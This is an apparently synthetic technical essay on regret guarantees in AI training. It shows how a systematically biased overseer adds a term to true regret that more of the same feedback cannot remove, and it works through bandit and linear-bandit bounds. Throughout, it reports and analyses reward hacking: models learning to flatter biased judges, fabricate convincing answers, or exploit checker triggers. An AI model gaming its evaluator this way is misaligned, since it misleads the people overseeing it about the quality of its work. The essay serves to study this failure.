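# Systematic overseer bias in regret guarantees for AI training

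## Regret, comparison policies and the overseer's judgement

A regret guarantee is a theorem that limits how much worse a program that learns from feedback will do, over a long run of decisions, than a chosen comparison policy. These theorems come from online learning, a branch of machine learning, and AI safety researchers use them because they assume very little about the situations the program will meet. They do assume that someone or something scores the program's decisions. In AI training, the scores come from the overseer, or judge, which is the person, group or model whose evaluations serve as the training signal. Overseers make mistakes, and some of those mistakes are consistently in the same direction. The theorem still holds when the scores contain such errors, but it only limits how much worse the program does as measured by those scores.

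### Rounds, losses and a comparison policy

In machine learning, a program usually builds a model from a training set, and then someone tests the model on new data. Online learning combines these two phases. Data arrive one item at a time, and in each round the learner acts, receives feedback and updates before the next round. Each action has a loss or a reward, which differ only in sign.

The textbook by Orabona (2019), *Online Learning*, starts from a guessing game. In every round an adversary picks a secret number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player then learns the number and pays the squared difference. How should one measure the player's skill? Total loss won't do. If the numbers are widely scattered, even the best possible guesser pays a lot. So Orabona subtracts what the best single guess, chosen in hindsight and repeated every round, would have paid on the same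 numbers. What remains is the regret. In general form, over T rounds,

Regret = Σ ℓₜ(xₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(u),

where ℓₜ is the loss function in round t, xₜ is the learner's choice in that round, and u is the choice of the comparison policy (the "comparator" in most of the literature). The learner doesn't need to know u in advance.

A good strategy for the guessing game is to guess the average of all the numbers so far. Orabona proves that its regret is never more than 4 + 4 ln T, even if the adversary chooses each number after seeing the guess. The regret grows this slowly because one new number can shift an average of t numbers only by an amount of order 1/t, and these shifts add up to roughly ln T. After a million rounds, the regret is below 60.

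Most problems are harder, and the usual bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds, T. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) works through the standard case, in which a learner has k actions, each with a reward between 0 and h per round, and sees after every round what reward each action would have given. The exponential weights algorithm picks actions at random, and multiplies up the chance of picking an action each time that action's reward is high. Its expected regret over T rounds is at most 2h√(T ln k). The algorithm needs randomness because an adversary can predict a deterministic learner's next action, give it a reward of 0 and give every other action 1. The learner's regret is then at least half a unit per round, however many rounds there are.

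Regret of order √T is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Its average per round therefore shrinks towards zero:

| Rounds (T) | Total regret, if equal to √T | Average regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

Textbooks call a learner like this "no-regret", which is a slightly misleading name, since the total in the middle column never stops rising.

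The value of a regret bound depends on the comparison policy. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives two examples in *Online guarantees and AI control*. The learner might be compared with every strategy that a living human could carry out, or with every linear classifier (a very simple kind of statistical rule). The formula is the same in both cases, but the learner would be superhuman only in the first.

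### Losses that come from a judge

Orabona notes that regret is, strictly speaking, also a function of the losses, but drops them from the notation for simplicity. This is harmless in a textbook, where the losses are given, but it matters more when the losses are an overseer's judgements.

Suppose that the player in the guessing game sees only a referee's report of each secret number, and that the report is always 0.1 too high. Suppose also that the secret numbers stay below 0.9, so that the reports stay below 1. The averaging strategy keeps its logarithmic bound, because the theorem holds for any sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, including the reports. But the best single guess in hindsight is now the average of the reports, so the theorem compares the player with that average and not with the average of the secret numbers.

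A system that learns from an overseer's scores is in the player's position. The true reward of an action is how good the action really is, and its judged reward is the average score the overseer gives it. Judged regret is regret measured in judged reward, and true regret is regret measured in true reward. A theorem about a learner that receives only scores can bound only judged regret, and its comparison policy is the one with the highest judged reward. The theorem does not guarantee that this policy also has the highest true reward.

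### Bandits and pairwise comparisons

Exponential weights requires a score for every action, including those the learner didn't choose. Training rarely provides all of these scores. When a chatbot gives an answer, typically only that answer is scored. Feedback on the chosen action alone is called bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, in a foreword to Orabona's book, gives the example of a program that must put one of ten labels on each item. With full feedback, the program learns the correct label after each attempt, but with bandit feedback it learns only whether its own label was right.

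A bandit learner has to spend some rounds trying actions that look poor to find out whether they are, and this raises its regret bound. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the best achievable rate is √(AT), where A is the number of actions and T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, that is 10√T with a hundred actions, compared with roughly 2√T for a learner with full feedback.

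The learner still needs to estimate the payoffs of the actions it did not take. In the method Hartline describes, the learner divides the payoff it receives by the probability with which it chose the action, and records zero for every other action. Suppose an action pays 0.5 and the learner picks it a quarter of the time. It records 2 on those rounds and 0 on the rest, so the average is correct at 0.5, even though each entry is far off. The proof first establishes the regret bound for the recorded numbers, then takes averages to convert it into a bound for the actual payoffs. That conversion works only because the recorded numbers are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average.

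So the theory tolerates large errors in individual entries, provided that the errors cancel. But each entry is an unbiased estimate of the payoff the method receives. If that payoff is an overseer's score, the method recovers the overseer's average score and cannot correct any systematic error in it.

Much of the feedback in AI training comes from pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that developers use comparisons because people are inconsistent when they have to put a number on an answer. A statistical model then converts the choices into scores. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each answer a hidden score and makes the chance that people prefer one answer to another depend on the gap between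 the two answers' scores. A second AI model, the reward model, learns scores that fit the recorded choices and then takes over the scoring. Developers may gather all the comparisons beforehand or keep gathering them while the system changes. Regret theory fits the second arrangement more naturally.

### A scale that wobbles and a scale that reads heavy

Averaging reduces an overseer's random errors but not its systematic ones. The teaching text *Noise* illustrates this with two bathroom scales and a person who weighs 70 kilograms. The first scale wobbles, reading too high about as often as too low. If a single reading is typically off by a kilogram, the mean of a hundred independent readings is typically off by a tenth of a kilogram. The second scale always reads two kilograms heavy, so the mean is 72 kilograms no matter how many readings the person takes.

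The international committee JCGM defines standard terms for this in its vocabulary of measurement. Systematic error is the component of measurement error that stays constant, or varies predictably, when someone repeats a measurement. Random error is the component that varies unpredictably, and JCGM adds that its expected value is "generally assumed to be zero". Anyone who knows the size of a systematic error can correct for it. For example, someone with an accurate 20-kilogram weight can put it on the scale that reads heavy, see 22, and subtract two kilograms from later readings. Someone without such a weight may well think this scale is the better of the two because it gives the same answer every time.

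Overseers make both random and systematic errors. A tired rater may click the wrong button or mark the same answer differently on different days. These errors average out over enough judgements, and an overseer who makes only errors of this sort supplies the unbiased numbers that the bandit proof requires. Other errors are shared by raters as a group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists verbosity and formatting habits among the biases that enter preference data. If raters generally prefer the longer of two equally good answers, hiring more raters of the same sort gives a more precise estimate of that preference but doesn't remove the bias.

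The judged reward of an action a is r(a) + b(a), where r(a) is its true reward and b(a) is the systematic bias, the part of the overseer's error that remains after averaging. The bias depends on a because it can differ from one action to the next, unlike the constant two-kilogram error of the scale.

### Why training leans on fallible overseers

Some tasks need almost no overseer. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a test suite shows whether code runs. No such check exists for advice, summaries or research plans, so somebody has to judge them. In preference training (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), people compare outputs, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the developer trains the system to score well with the reward model. Lambert calls the resulting target a proxy, which rests on the belief that what paid labellers reward in a controlled setting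 is what users want. Language models now do much of the judging, since they are cheaper than people and, from about the GPT-4 generation on, consistent enough to be useful, though the leading laboratories still prize human preference data. These models can have biases of their own. People, meanwhile, may be unable to tell whether the work of very capable systems is good. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes one proposed remedy, in which two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a human judge decides between them, and training rewards each according to the verdict. The arguments help the judge, but training still depends on the judge's decision.

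Lambert also writes that when training pushes too hard on a proxy, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the answers levels off and then falls. The system does get better at earning the score, but "the metric itself was never quite right". In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, a model memorises its training examples and does worse at the same task on new ones.

A regret bound is useful for arguing that a system is safe mainly because it is an online guarantee, which holds for any sequence of cases. Christiano contrasts it with the more familiar kind of guarantee, which covers new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the training data. Christiano regards that condition as close to useless for rigorous argument about real systems, because the world after training normally differs from the world during it. Under a regret bound, the learner may do badly for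 a while if the inputs shift, but those losses count towards a total that the theorem caps, provided that training continues.

The cap is on a total, though, and Christiano points out that gains on trivial predictions can therefore add up to offset serious failures on important ones. Suppose a predictor only has to match human performance overall, but is far better than any human at forecasting some trivial detail. If there are few enough important predictions, it could get every one of them completely wrong and still satisfy the guarantee. Christiano thinks this would be very unnatural behaviour. Christiano suggests ruling it out by adding simple modifications of the predictor to the comparison class, such as a human who consults the predictor but overrides it on important decisions, but calls this fix unsatisfying.

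Buhl and colleagues use regret bounds in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use. They limit it to settings where a few bad decisions can do little damage, so Christiano's example matters much less. They also have to assume that the human input rewards correct answers reliably enough. Related work has needed a similar assumption. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* discusses an earlier proof of sublinear regret for an agent that can delegate decisions to an advisor, where only the advisor sees the reward. The proof assumed that the advisor was more likely to choose the best action than any other. An advisor that consistently preferred second-best actions would violate this assumption, which the post describes as rather strong.

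Suppose a system has trained long enough that its judged regret per round is close to zero, and the overseer's errors do not all cancel. What does this imply about the system's true regret?

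## A biased judge and two answers: where the extra term comes from

Suppose a chatbot gets the same question in every round and has two possible answers. One is correct and has a true reward of 0.60. The other flatters the user and has a true reward of 0.50. On average, the judge scores the correct answer accurately but adds 0.15 to the flattering one, so the judged rewards are 0.60 and 0.65.

Training runs for 10,000 rounds, and the learner's judged regret is √T, or 100. The comparison policy in that figure is to flatter every time, since flattery has the highest judged reward. Each correct answer therefore costs the learner 0.05, and a judged regret of 100 means that it gave 2,000 correct answers and 8,000 flattering ones. By the true standard, the flattering answers are the mistakes. They cost 0.10 each, so the true regret is 800. A learner that flattered in every round would lose 1,000,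 and longer training brings the learner closer to that rate:

| Rounds | Judged regret | Correct answers | True regret | True regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 800 | 0.080 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 98,000 | 0.098 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 9,980,000 | 0.0998 |

Judged regret per round shrinks towards zero, as the theorem guarantees, while true regret per round rises towards 0.10. A learner that is better at reducing judged regret approaches 0.10 sooner. If its judged regret were only 10 after 10,000 rounds, it would have given 200 correct answers and its true regret would be 980.

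If the judge instead adds only 0.05 to flattery, the judged rewards are 0.60 for the correct answer and 0.55 for the flattering one, so the correct answer ranks first again. A judged regret of 100 now means 2,000 flattering answers, which together lose 200 in true reward. After a million rounds the true regret is 2,000, or 0.002 per round, and the per-round regret keeps shrinking. The bias floor, meaning the part of true regret that grows in proportion to T and that more training on the same feedback cannot remove, is zero. The bias still slows learning, because the gap between the judged rewards is half the true gap.

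### Deriving the extra term

The same calculation works for any number of actions. Write aₜ for the action the learner chooses in round t and u for the comparison action, which in the example is the correct answer. True regret is

Σ [r(u) − r(aₜ)].

Judged reward is j(a) = r(a) + b(a), so r(a) = j(a) − b(a). Substituting this for both actions gives

Σ [j(u) − b(u) − j(aₜ) + b(aₜ)],

and collecting the judged rewards and the biases separately gives

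True regret = Σ [j(u) − j(aₜ)] + Σ [b(aₜ) − b(u)].

The sum of judged rewards is the judged regret against u. The other sum is the extra term, which is the bias on the chosen action minus the bias on the comparison action, added up over all rounds. This is an exact identity.

If no bias is larger than B in either direction, the extra term is at most 2B per round. It reaches 2B when the judge overrates the chosen action by B and underrates the comparison action by B. The judged regret against u is also no larger than the judged regret against the action with the highest judged reward, which is the quantity that the theorem limits. So

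True regret ≤ judged regret + 2BT.

If a learner flatters in all 10,000 rounds, its judged regret against the correct answer is −500, because the judge scores the learner 0.05 higher in each round. Adding the biases, which total 1,500, gives a true regret of 1,000, as before. The inequality is much less precise. With B = 0.15 and a judged regret of 100, it allows a true regret of up to 3,100.

A similar term appears for systems that act over many steps and give later rewards less weight. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) study systems that train inside a learned simulation with a learned reward. If each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, their bound multiplies the largest reward error by 1/(1 − γ) instead of T. For γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 100. The bound has another term for errors in the simulation. The bound held in all 525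 configurations they tested, but in the median case the actual gap was 1.5% of what the bound allowed.

### When bias does no lasting harm

A bias that is equal for all actions cancels, because b(aₜ) − b(u) is then zero in every round. For example, a judge who adds 0.15 to every answer leaves the learner's choice unchanged. The bias can even differ between questions, as long as it is the same for every answer to a given question. Pairwise comparisons never reveal such a shared bias. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* that these comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so they determine rewards only up to an added constant.

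Cancellation also gives a tighter bound on true regret. Subtracting 0.075 from both judged rewards in the example changes no decision, but it turns the biases of 0 and 0.15 into −0.075 and +0.075. This lowers B to 0.075 and the bound from 3,100 to 1,600.

An unequal bias creates a floor only if it is large enough to change which action the judge scores highest. With two answers, the extra credit for flattery has to exceed the true gap of 0.10. The floor is zero for any smaller amount and 0.10 per round for any larger amount, because the learner can do no worse than flatter every time. At exactly 0.10 the two answers tie, so the judged regret is zero whatever the learner does, and the true regret could be anything from 0 to 1,000.

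Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, found a similar condition for a learner that must pick the best of several options from partly corrupted data. In their example, a researcher surveys academics to find the department with the highest median salary, but some respondents hide their salaries or misread the question. Each department's median remains uncertain by some amount, even with infinitely many replies. The number of replies needed depends on the "effective gap", which is the true gap between two departments' medians minus the uncertainty in each. If the effective gap isn't positive, the researcher may never be able to identify the best department, however many replies come in. In the chatbot example, subtracting the bias from the true gap leaves 0.05 for the mild judge and −0.05 for the judge who adds 0.15.

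### Bias on some of the rounds

Some judges are biased only on certain questions. Safety arguments often describe the resulting loss using ε, the fraction of rounds in which the trained system gives a wrong answer, and the stakes ρ, the largest difference in true reward that a single decision can make. Over T rounds, the system gives εT wrong answers, each of which reduces the true reward by at most ρ, so the true regret is at most ρεT.

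A learner that always flatters has ε = 1 and ρ = 0.10, which gives 1,000 again. Now suppose the judge overrates flattery only when users ask about their own work, which is 5% of the questions. A learner that flatters on exactly those questions loses 0.10 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 50. This loss is much smaller, but it still doubles when the number of rounds doubles.

Shi and colleagues prove a bound of this form for pairwise comparisons. In each round, M raters compare the learner's output with one from a fixed reference policy. A rater's probability of preferring the learner's output can differ from an ideal judge's, and ω is the limit on the sum of these differences over all T rounds. Ignoring logarithmic factors and constants, their algorithm has a regret of √(T/M) + ω, and they prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. If a rater's probabilities are off by 0.10 in 5% of 10,000 rounds,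 ω is 50. Regret can be sublinear only if ω grows more slowly than T, so the raters' average error has to shrink towards zero during training, which doesn't happen when raters have a fixed habit.

The additive form also depends on the learning algorithm. Shi and colleagues show that a standard method, which pools all the labels and treats them as unbiased, can have regret of order ω√T. With ω = 50 and 10,000 rounds, ω√T is 5,000, while ω alone is 50. The derivation above assumed a limit on judged regret. That limit doesn't hold for this method, because the biased labels don't fit the model it uses to generalise from one output to another. In related problems, the extra term grows with the number of features in the model.

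### Why more of the same feedback cannot remove the term

Even a cleverer learner can't detect the bias and correct for it if it has only the judge's scores. Suppose the judge gives two answers, X and Y, an average score of 0.5 each. In one world, X is worth 0.5 + B and Y is worth 0.5 − B. In the other, these values are swapped. The judge's bias has size B in both worlds, and the scores have the same distribution.

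The learner therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. If it chooses X in n of the T rounds on average, it loses 2Bn in the world where Y is better and 2B(T − n) in the world where X is better. These losses add up to 2BT, so at least one is BT or more. With B = 0.15 and 10,000 rounds, that is 1,500. A learner that tosses a coin loses exactly BT in each world, even though its judged regret is zero throughout, and no learner can improve on that worst case.

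The proof by Shi and colleagues has the same structure, with raters whose labels are coin flips. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to feedback that is biased only in some situations and proves that a learner with a limited number of queries cannot tell the possible worlds apart.

So the learner can't reduce the term with this feedback alone, but it can with other information. One trustworthy measurement of X would be enough to tell the two worlds apart. A more accurate judge makes B smaller. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* also shows that the learner can overcome the lower bound with a calibration oracle, an outside source that directs the learner's queries to the situations where feedback is informative. Knowing the form of the bias can also help. In *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025), the bias on an option depends on how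 often that option came up in the past. The learner can use that structure to correct the scores, and its regret is sublinear again.

### Hiring more raters

Extra judgements from the same source don't count as outside information. Timor and colleagues show why for policy-gradient training, in which the system tries out its current policy, estimates which small change would raise its reward, and makes that change. Random errors in the rewards that average zero leave the estimate correct on average but make it more variable, and the added variance is inversely proportional to the number of trials, K. With systematic bias, the expected squared error of the estimate has two parts: the variance of a single trial divided by K, and the squared size of the gradient of the total bias, which doesn't depend on K.

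Let p be the probability that the chatbot flatters. Its expected true reward is 0.60 − 0.10p, so the correct gradient is −0.10 and training should lower p. The expected bias is 0.15p, which adds 0.15 to the gradient. The gradient estimates therefore average +0.05, and training raises p. Running a thousand times as many trials would only bring the estimate closer to +0.05. With the milder bias of 0.05, the estimates average −0.05, which has the correct sign but half the correct size. A bias shared by both answers adds nothing to the gradient.

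Adding raters likewise reduces only the statistical part of the bound from Shi and colleagues. Using a hundred raters instead of one over 10,000 rounds reduces that part from 100 to 10 but leaves ω unchanged, because in the worst case all raters share the same deviation. Pooling raters does reduce the bias if their individual biases differ and partly cancel.

A judge's bias affects how a developer should spend money on ratings. Timor and colleagues work out when to buy many cheap, noisy ratings and when to buy fewer careful ones. If spending more can't reduce the random error below some floor, the best plan is to buy the cheapest ratings and run more trials. That advice holds only for errors that average to zero. If the cheap raters all like flattery, the plan gives a very precise estimate of a gradient that is biased toward flattery.

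### Regular errors and noisy labels

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects the errors of real raters to be lethal once AI is powerful enough. Item 20 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe, is that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of their ratings would then predict the errors too, and give high scores to outputs that exploit them. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would kill the people who gave them.

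Zack M. Davis puts the opposing case in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between the optimist Simplicia and the pessimist Doomimir. Simplicia points out that neural networks learn well from data in which wrong labels heavily outnumber correct ones, so she asks why biased ratings would cause death rather than a small loss of performance.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled image they added up to 100 with random labels, and the best network still got more than 90% of test images right. At the highest ratio, about 11 of every 101 labels for each digit were correct and each wrong digit appeared about 10 times, so the correct label was still the most common. The network needed more data when this lead was smaller. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed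 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 noisy labels for each clean one, and 10,000 when there were 50.

Rolnick and colleagues also skewed the errors towards particular wrong digits. Accuracy held up as long as the correct label kept a small lead. In the most extreme setting, one wrong label was as common as the correct one. So the experiments cover biases smaller than the true gap, where the formula also gives a floor of zero. They don't test the case that worries Yudkowsky, a judge who usually prefers the wrong answer. The noisy labels also depended only on the digit, not on the particular image, so the network couldn't predict mistakes from the features of individual images.

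Reinforcement learning also differs from image recognition in that the learner's own outputs determine which of the judge's errors come up. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic answer checkers, says that a system can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error but not a random one. Suppose a checker randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. Correct answers then score 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2. Strictly speaking, these errors are biases, since they don't average to zero for either kind of answer, but they only shrink the gap from 1 to 0.6, and correct answers still score higher on average.

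*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) tested both kinds of error on language models learning to solve arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate checker, the models went from about 20% correct to about 90%. Moderate random errors delayed the improvement but hardly changed the final result. Wrongly rejecting correct answers in a certain format also caused only a delay, because the models switched to another format. The models still improved when the checker rejected every answer in English. One learned to answer in Chinese, and the other got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. In terms of the formula, some correct answers still had no bias against them, so a correct answer still had the highest judged reward.

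Wrongly accepting bad answers did more harm. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, it accepted nearly all wrong answers by about step 50, and progress stalled. When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the models began their answers with that word, mostly kept reasoning correctly, and levelled off below their normal performance. When the trigger was "python", they wrote imitation code with made-up output, and accuracy collapsed almost to zero. In each case a wrong answer could earn the same full score of 1 as a correct one. This is the exact tie from the two-answer example, in which the judged scores don't determine the true regret. The outcome depended on the habits that came with the trigger.

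The checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to how training would go. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept near-misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse. A developer who wants to use the ρεT form therefore can't take ε from a test of the judge before training.

Egashira and colleagues also tried adding outside information by switching to an accurate checker for some of the training steps. Using it once every ten steps was enough to turn most of the plateaus into delays, but the collapsing run needed it every other step. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work, which passed both checkers.

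These results support Yudkowsky's claim that training finds regular errors, at least when the errors are simple. The damage ranges from almost none to total failure at the task, but failing at arithmetic is far less serious than killing people. To cause deaths, the system would need to be able to take a disastrous action that raters score above every good alternative.

### Widening the search

The bound of 2BT holds only if B covers every action the learner can reach, not just those someone has checked. Suppose a more capable chatbot finds a third answer, a polished fabrication with invented references. Its true reward is 0.10, but the judge is fooled and adds 0.60, so its judged reward of 0.70 beats both other answers. Although the judge is no worse than before, B has risen from 0.15 to 0.60 and the floor from 0.10 to 0.50 per round.

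John Wentworth makes this point to Eli Tyre in a written discussion of item 20, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. Wentworth replies that it needn't be if it is slightly off everywhere, but that human ratings are "spectacularly far off" in many situations. He makes an exception for bad actions that also get low scores, which is consistent with the formula for true regret. If an answer is worth 0.10 and the judge adds 0.30, its score is 0.40, so a learner that can earn 0.60 elsewhere has no reason to choose it.

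Because optimisation selects for high scores, stronger optimisation favours actions that the judge overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a mixture of real quality and a spurious feature that raters happened to reward. As training optimises this reward more strongly, the spurious feature can come to dominate the system's choice of outputs. In a two-output example in an appendix, preference training lowers the true acceptance rate, even though the reward had looked predictive in training.

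Simplicia's remaining argument is about how far training searches. Simplicia agrees that picking the highest-rated of all possible programs would produce one that seizes the reward button, but argues that actual training starts from a model of human text, makes limited changes and stops early. If these limits keep the fabricated answer out of reach, B can stay at 0.15. They may also keep out answers better than the correct one at 0.60, and a regret bound that compares the learner only with policies it can reach would not count that loss.

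## Linear bandits with a wrong model: how a small bias can grow

The 2BT from the previous section is added to judged regret, so it describes the whole loss only if the learner can keep judged regret low. A chatbot has too many possible answers to try each one, so it has to generalise, using the scores of answers it has given to predict the scores of answers it hasn't. If the model behind those predictions is slightly wrong, judged regret can grow by much more than 2B every round. Theorists have worked this out most fully for the linear bandit.

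### Predicting rewards from features

In a linear bandit, every action comes with a list of d numbers called features. For a chatbot's answer, one feature might be its length and another how strongly it agrees with the user. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the unknown weights θ are the same for all actions:

r(a) = θ₁x₁(a) + … + θ_d x_d(a).

The learner therefore has only d weights to estimate, however many actions there are. According to *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017), news recommenders typically work with hundreds of features and a hundred to a thousand times as many articles. A learner that ignores features has the usual bandit regret rate of √(AT) for A actions, while the standard linear algorithms achieve d√T. With 100 features and 100,000 actions, these rates are about 316√T and 100√T, and adding actions raises only the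 first.

Real rewards are rarely an exact weighted sum. The literature calls the discrepancy misspecification and writes it as an extra term:

r(a) = θ₁x₁(a) + … + θ_d x_d(a) + m(a), with m(a) between −B and B.

B, which bounded the overseer's bias in the previous section, here bounds the error in the learner's model. For now, the feedback is the true reward plus unbiased random error, so only the model is wrong.

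### One changed reward

Ghosh and colleagues proved that if an algorithm's regret is of order d√T on every truly linear problem, then its regret is proportional to T on some problem that differs from a linear one only in the reward of a single action.

A numerical example illustrates their proof. Suppose an algorithm runs for a million rounds with one excellent action and 1,000 poor ones, each of which earns nearly one unit less reward per round. If its regret is 5,000, it chooses poor actions about 5,000 times in total, or five times each on average, so it tries at least one of them five times or fewer. Suppose that action's reward were instead high enough to make it the best. The algorithm would try it so rarely that it would have a fair chance of never detecting this, and in that case it would spend nearly all of the million rounds on the second-best action. The algorithm had low regret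 on linear problems because it seldom tried actions that the model had ruled out.

This result holds only if the change is large, close to the whole range of rewards, and the number of actions grows with √T. A learner that ignored the features would have regret of order √(AT), about 32,000 here, instead of close to a million.

Ghosh and colleagues therefore propose testing the model first. Their algorithm tries d + 1 actions several times each, fits the weights to d of them and checks whether those weights predict the remaining one. If they don't, it drops the features. The test would probably miss a single changed action, but it can catch errors spread over many actions. They tried the algorithm on search-engine ratings from Yahoo, grouped into 500 actions with 50 features. The average reward was 1.13, and the best linear fit was off by 0.15 on average and by up to 0.67. With 70 trials per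 action, the test rejected the linear model and the algorithm avoided the high regret of using it, but ten trials per action were too few for the test to reject the model.

### Where the factor √d comes from

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, studied deviations that are small for every action. Their algorithm tries a carefully chosen set of actions, fits the weights, discards actions whose predicted reward is clearly too low, and repeats this with twice as many trials. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

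√(dT) + B√d·T.

With d = 100 and B = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 per round, which is ten times B.

The factor √d arises when the learner predicts the reward of an untried action. Suppose it has tried 100 actions, each with a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so that each reward reveals one weight. It now considers an action whose 100 features all equal 0.1. To predict the reward, it adds up a tenth of each of the 100 rewards it has seen. If each reward was 0.01 higher than the corresponding weight, the prediction is too high by 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1. Every prediction is a sum of observed rewards multiplied by coefficients, so its error can reach B times the total size of the coefficients. Lattimore and colleagues show that a learner can always choose its trials so that this total is at most √(2d).

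The prediction is this far off only when the errors all push it in the same direction. If their signs were random, it would typically be off by only about 0.01. Lattimore and colleagues note that the factor disappears in ordinary supervised learning, where the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, because only the average error matters. A bandit learner picks the action with the highest prediction, so its guarantee has to cover the worst error.

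Could a cleverer algorithm avoid the factor? Not in general. Lattimore and colleagues prove that for some sets of features, any algorithm can have regret of at least

B√((d − 1)/(8 ln A)) per round

during the first (A − 1)/2 rounds. In these sets, the actions' features point in almost unrelated directions. One action pays something and the others pay nothing, and the payoff is just small enough for a linear rule to fit every reward to within B. The features then give no usable clue about which action pays, so the learner has to go through them one by one.

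For the worked example, with 100 features and 20,000 actions, the square root is about 1.1, so the theorem guarantees a loss of only 0.011 per round, for about 10,000 rounds. The figure of 0.1 is therefore the scale of the upper bound, and a better algorithm might lose less. With 10,000 features, the guaranteed loss per round would be about 11B.

Accepting the factor lets the learner finish sooner. In a version of the problem without random error, with d = 100 and B = 0.01, about 630 well-chosen trials are enough to find an action within 0.3 of the best, while getting within about 0.01 can take more than 100,000.

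LinUCB, a standard algorithm, can do far worse than √d if the available actions change over time. It picks the action with the highest predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. In an example from Lattimore and colleagues, two features have true weights of ½ and −½. During the first half of training, each round offers only one action, with features (0.01, 0) in odd rounds and (0, 0.01) in even rounds. The linear rule gives rewards of 0.005 and −0.005. Deviations of −0.01 and +0.01 turn these into −0.005 and 0.005, so the learner estimates the weights as −½ and ½, with both signs reversed.

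In the second half, the learner chooses between an action with features (2, 1) and reward ½, and one with features (0, 0) and reward 0. It predicts a reward of −½ for the first action. If the first half was long enough to shrink the uncertainty bonus, LinUCB picks the second action in every remaining round, so a deviation of 0.01 leads to a loss of ½ per round. The learner never corrects its weights, because rewards from an action whose features are all zero don't change them.

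Lattimore and colleagues repair the algorithm by enlarging the bonus, which requires knowing B. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) finds the same factor of √d for systems that act over several steps, and proves that no algorithm can improve on it in the worst case. Its algorithm also requires knowing the size of the error.

### Wrong model or wrong feedback

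As long as the feedback is honest, a learner with enough time can avoid the linear term by ignoring the features and trying every action, which gives regret of order √(AT). With 20,000 actions, the average regret per round is about 0.1 after two million rounds and 0.01 after 200 million. The B√d·T term therefore comes from having too little time to check every action, and isn't a bias floor.

Trying every action gives the learner accurate estimates only of the judged rewards, so it doesn't help against a biased overseer. An exactly linear true reward doesn't help either, because the previous section's two worlds, in which X and Y swap values but get the same scores, can both fit a linear rule exactly. The worst-case loss is therefore still at least BT.

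A linear model can fit a biased overseer's scores perfectly. Suppose the overseer raises each score in proportion to how flattering the answer is, and flattery is one of the features. If the true reward is linear, the judged reward is linear too, so there is no misspecification and no √d term. The learner quickly converges on the overseer's weight for flattery instead of the true weight.

Conversely, a bias that is harmless in itself can do damage through the model. A judge who adds 0.01 to every answer's score doesn't change the ranking of the answers, but in the example with 100 features, an extra 0.01 on every tried action made the prediction too high by 0.1. Adding a feature that equals 1 for every action fixes this, because the model can then fit the constant separately.

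The algorithm receives the same numbers whether they are honest rewards that its model fits badly or biased scores of a linear reward. The bound of √(dT) + B√d·T therefore carries over to biased scores, but as a bound on judged regret. True regret needs the extra 2BT:

| Upper bound on true regret | Honest feedback, model off by at most B | Linear true reward, overseer's bias at most B |
|---|---|---|
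| Learner that predicts from features | √(dT) + B√d·T | √(dT) + B√d·T + 2BT |
| Learner that tries every action | √(AT) | √(AT) + 2BT |

With d = 100 and B = 0.01, the linear terms in the right-hand column are 0.12 per round for the learner that uses features and 0.02 for the one that doesn't.

*Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli, 2026) bounds the regret of a learner that observes rewards shifted by at most B. The bound includes a term linear in T, which is B√d·T up to logarithms. The regret is that "of the misspecified instance", so the shift counts as part of the reward. If the shift were an overseer's bias, the bound would limit only judged regret, which is measured by the overseer's scores.

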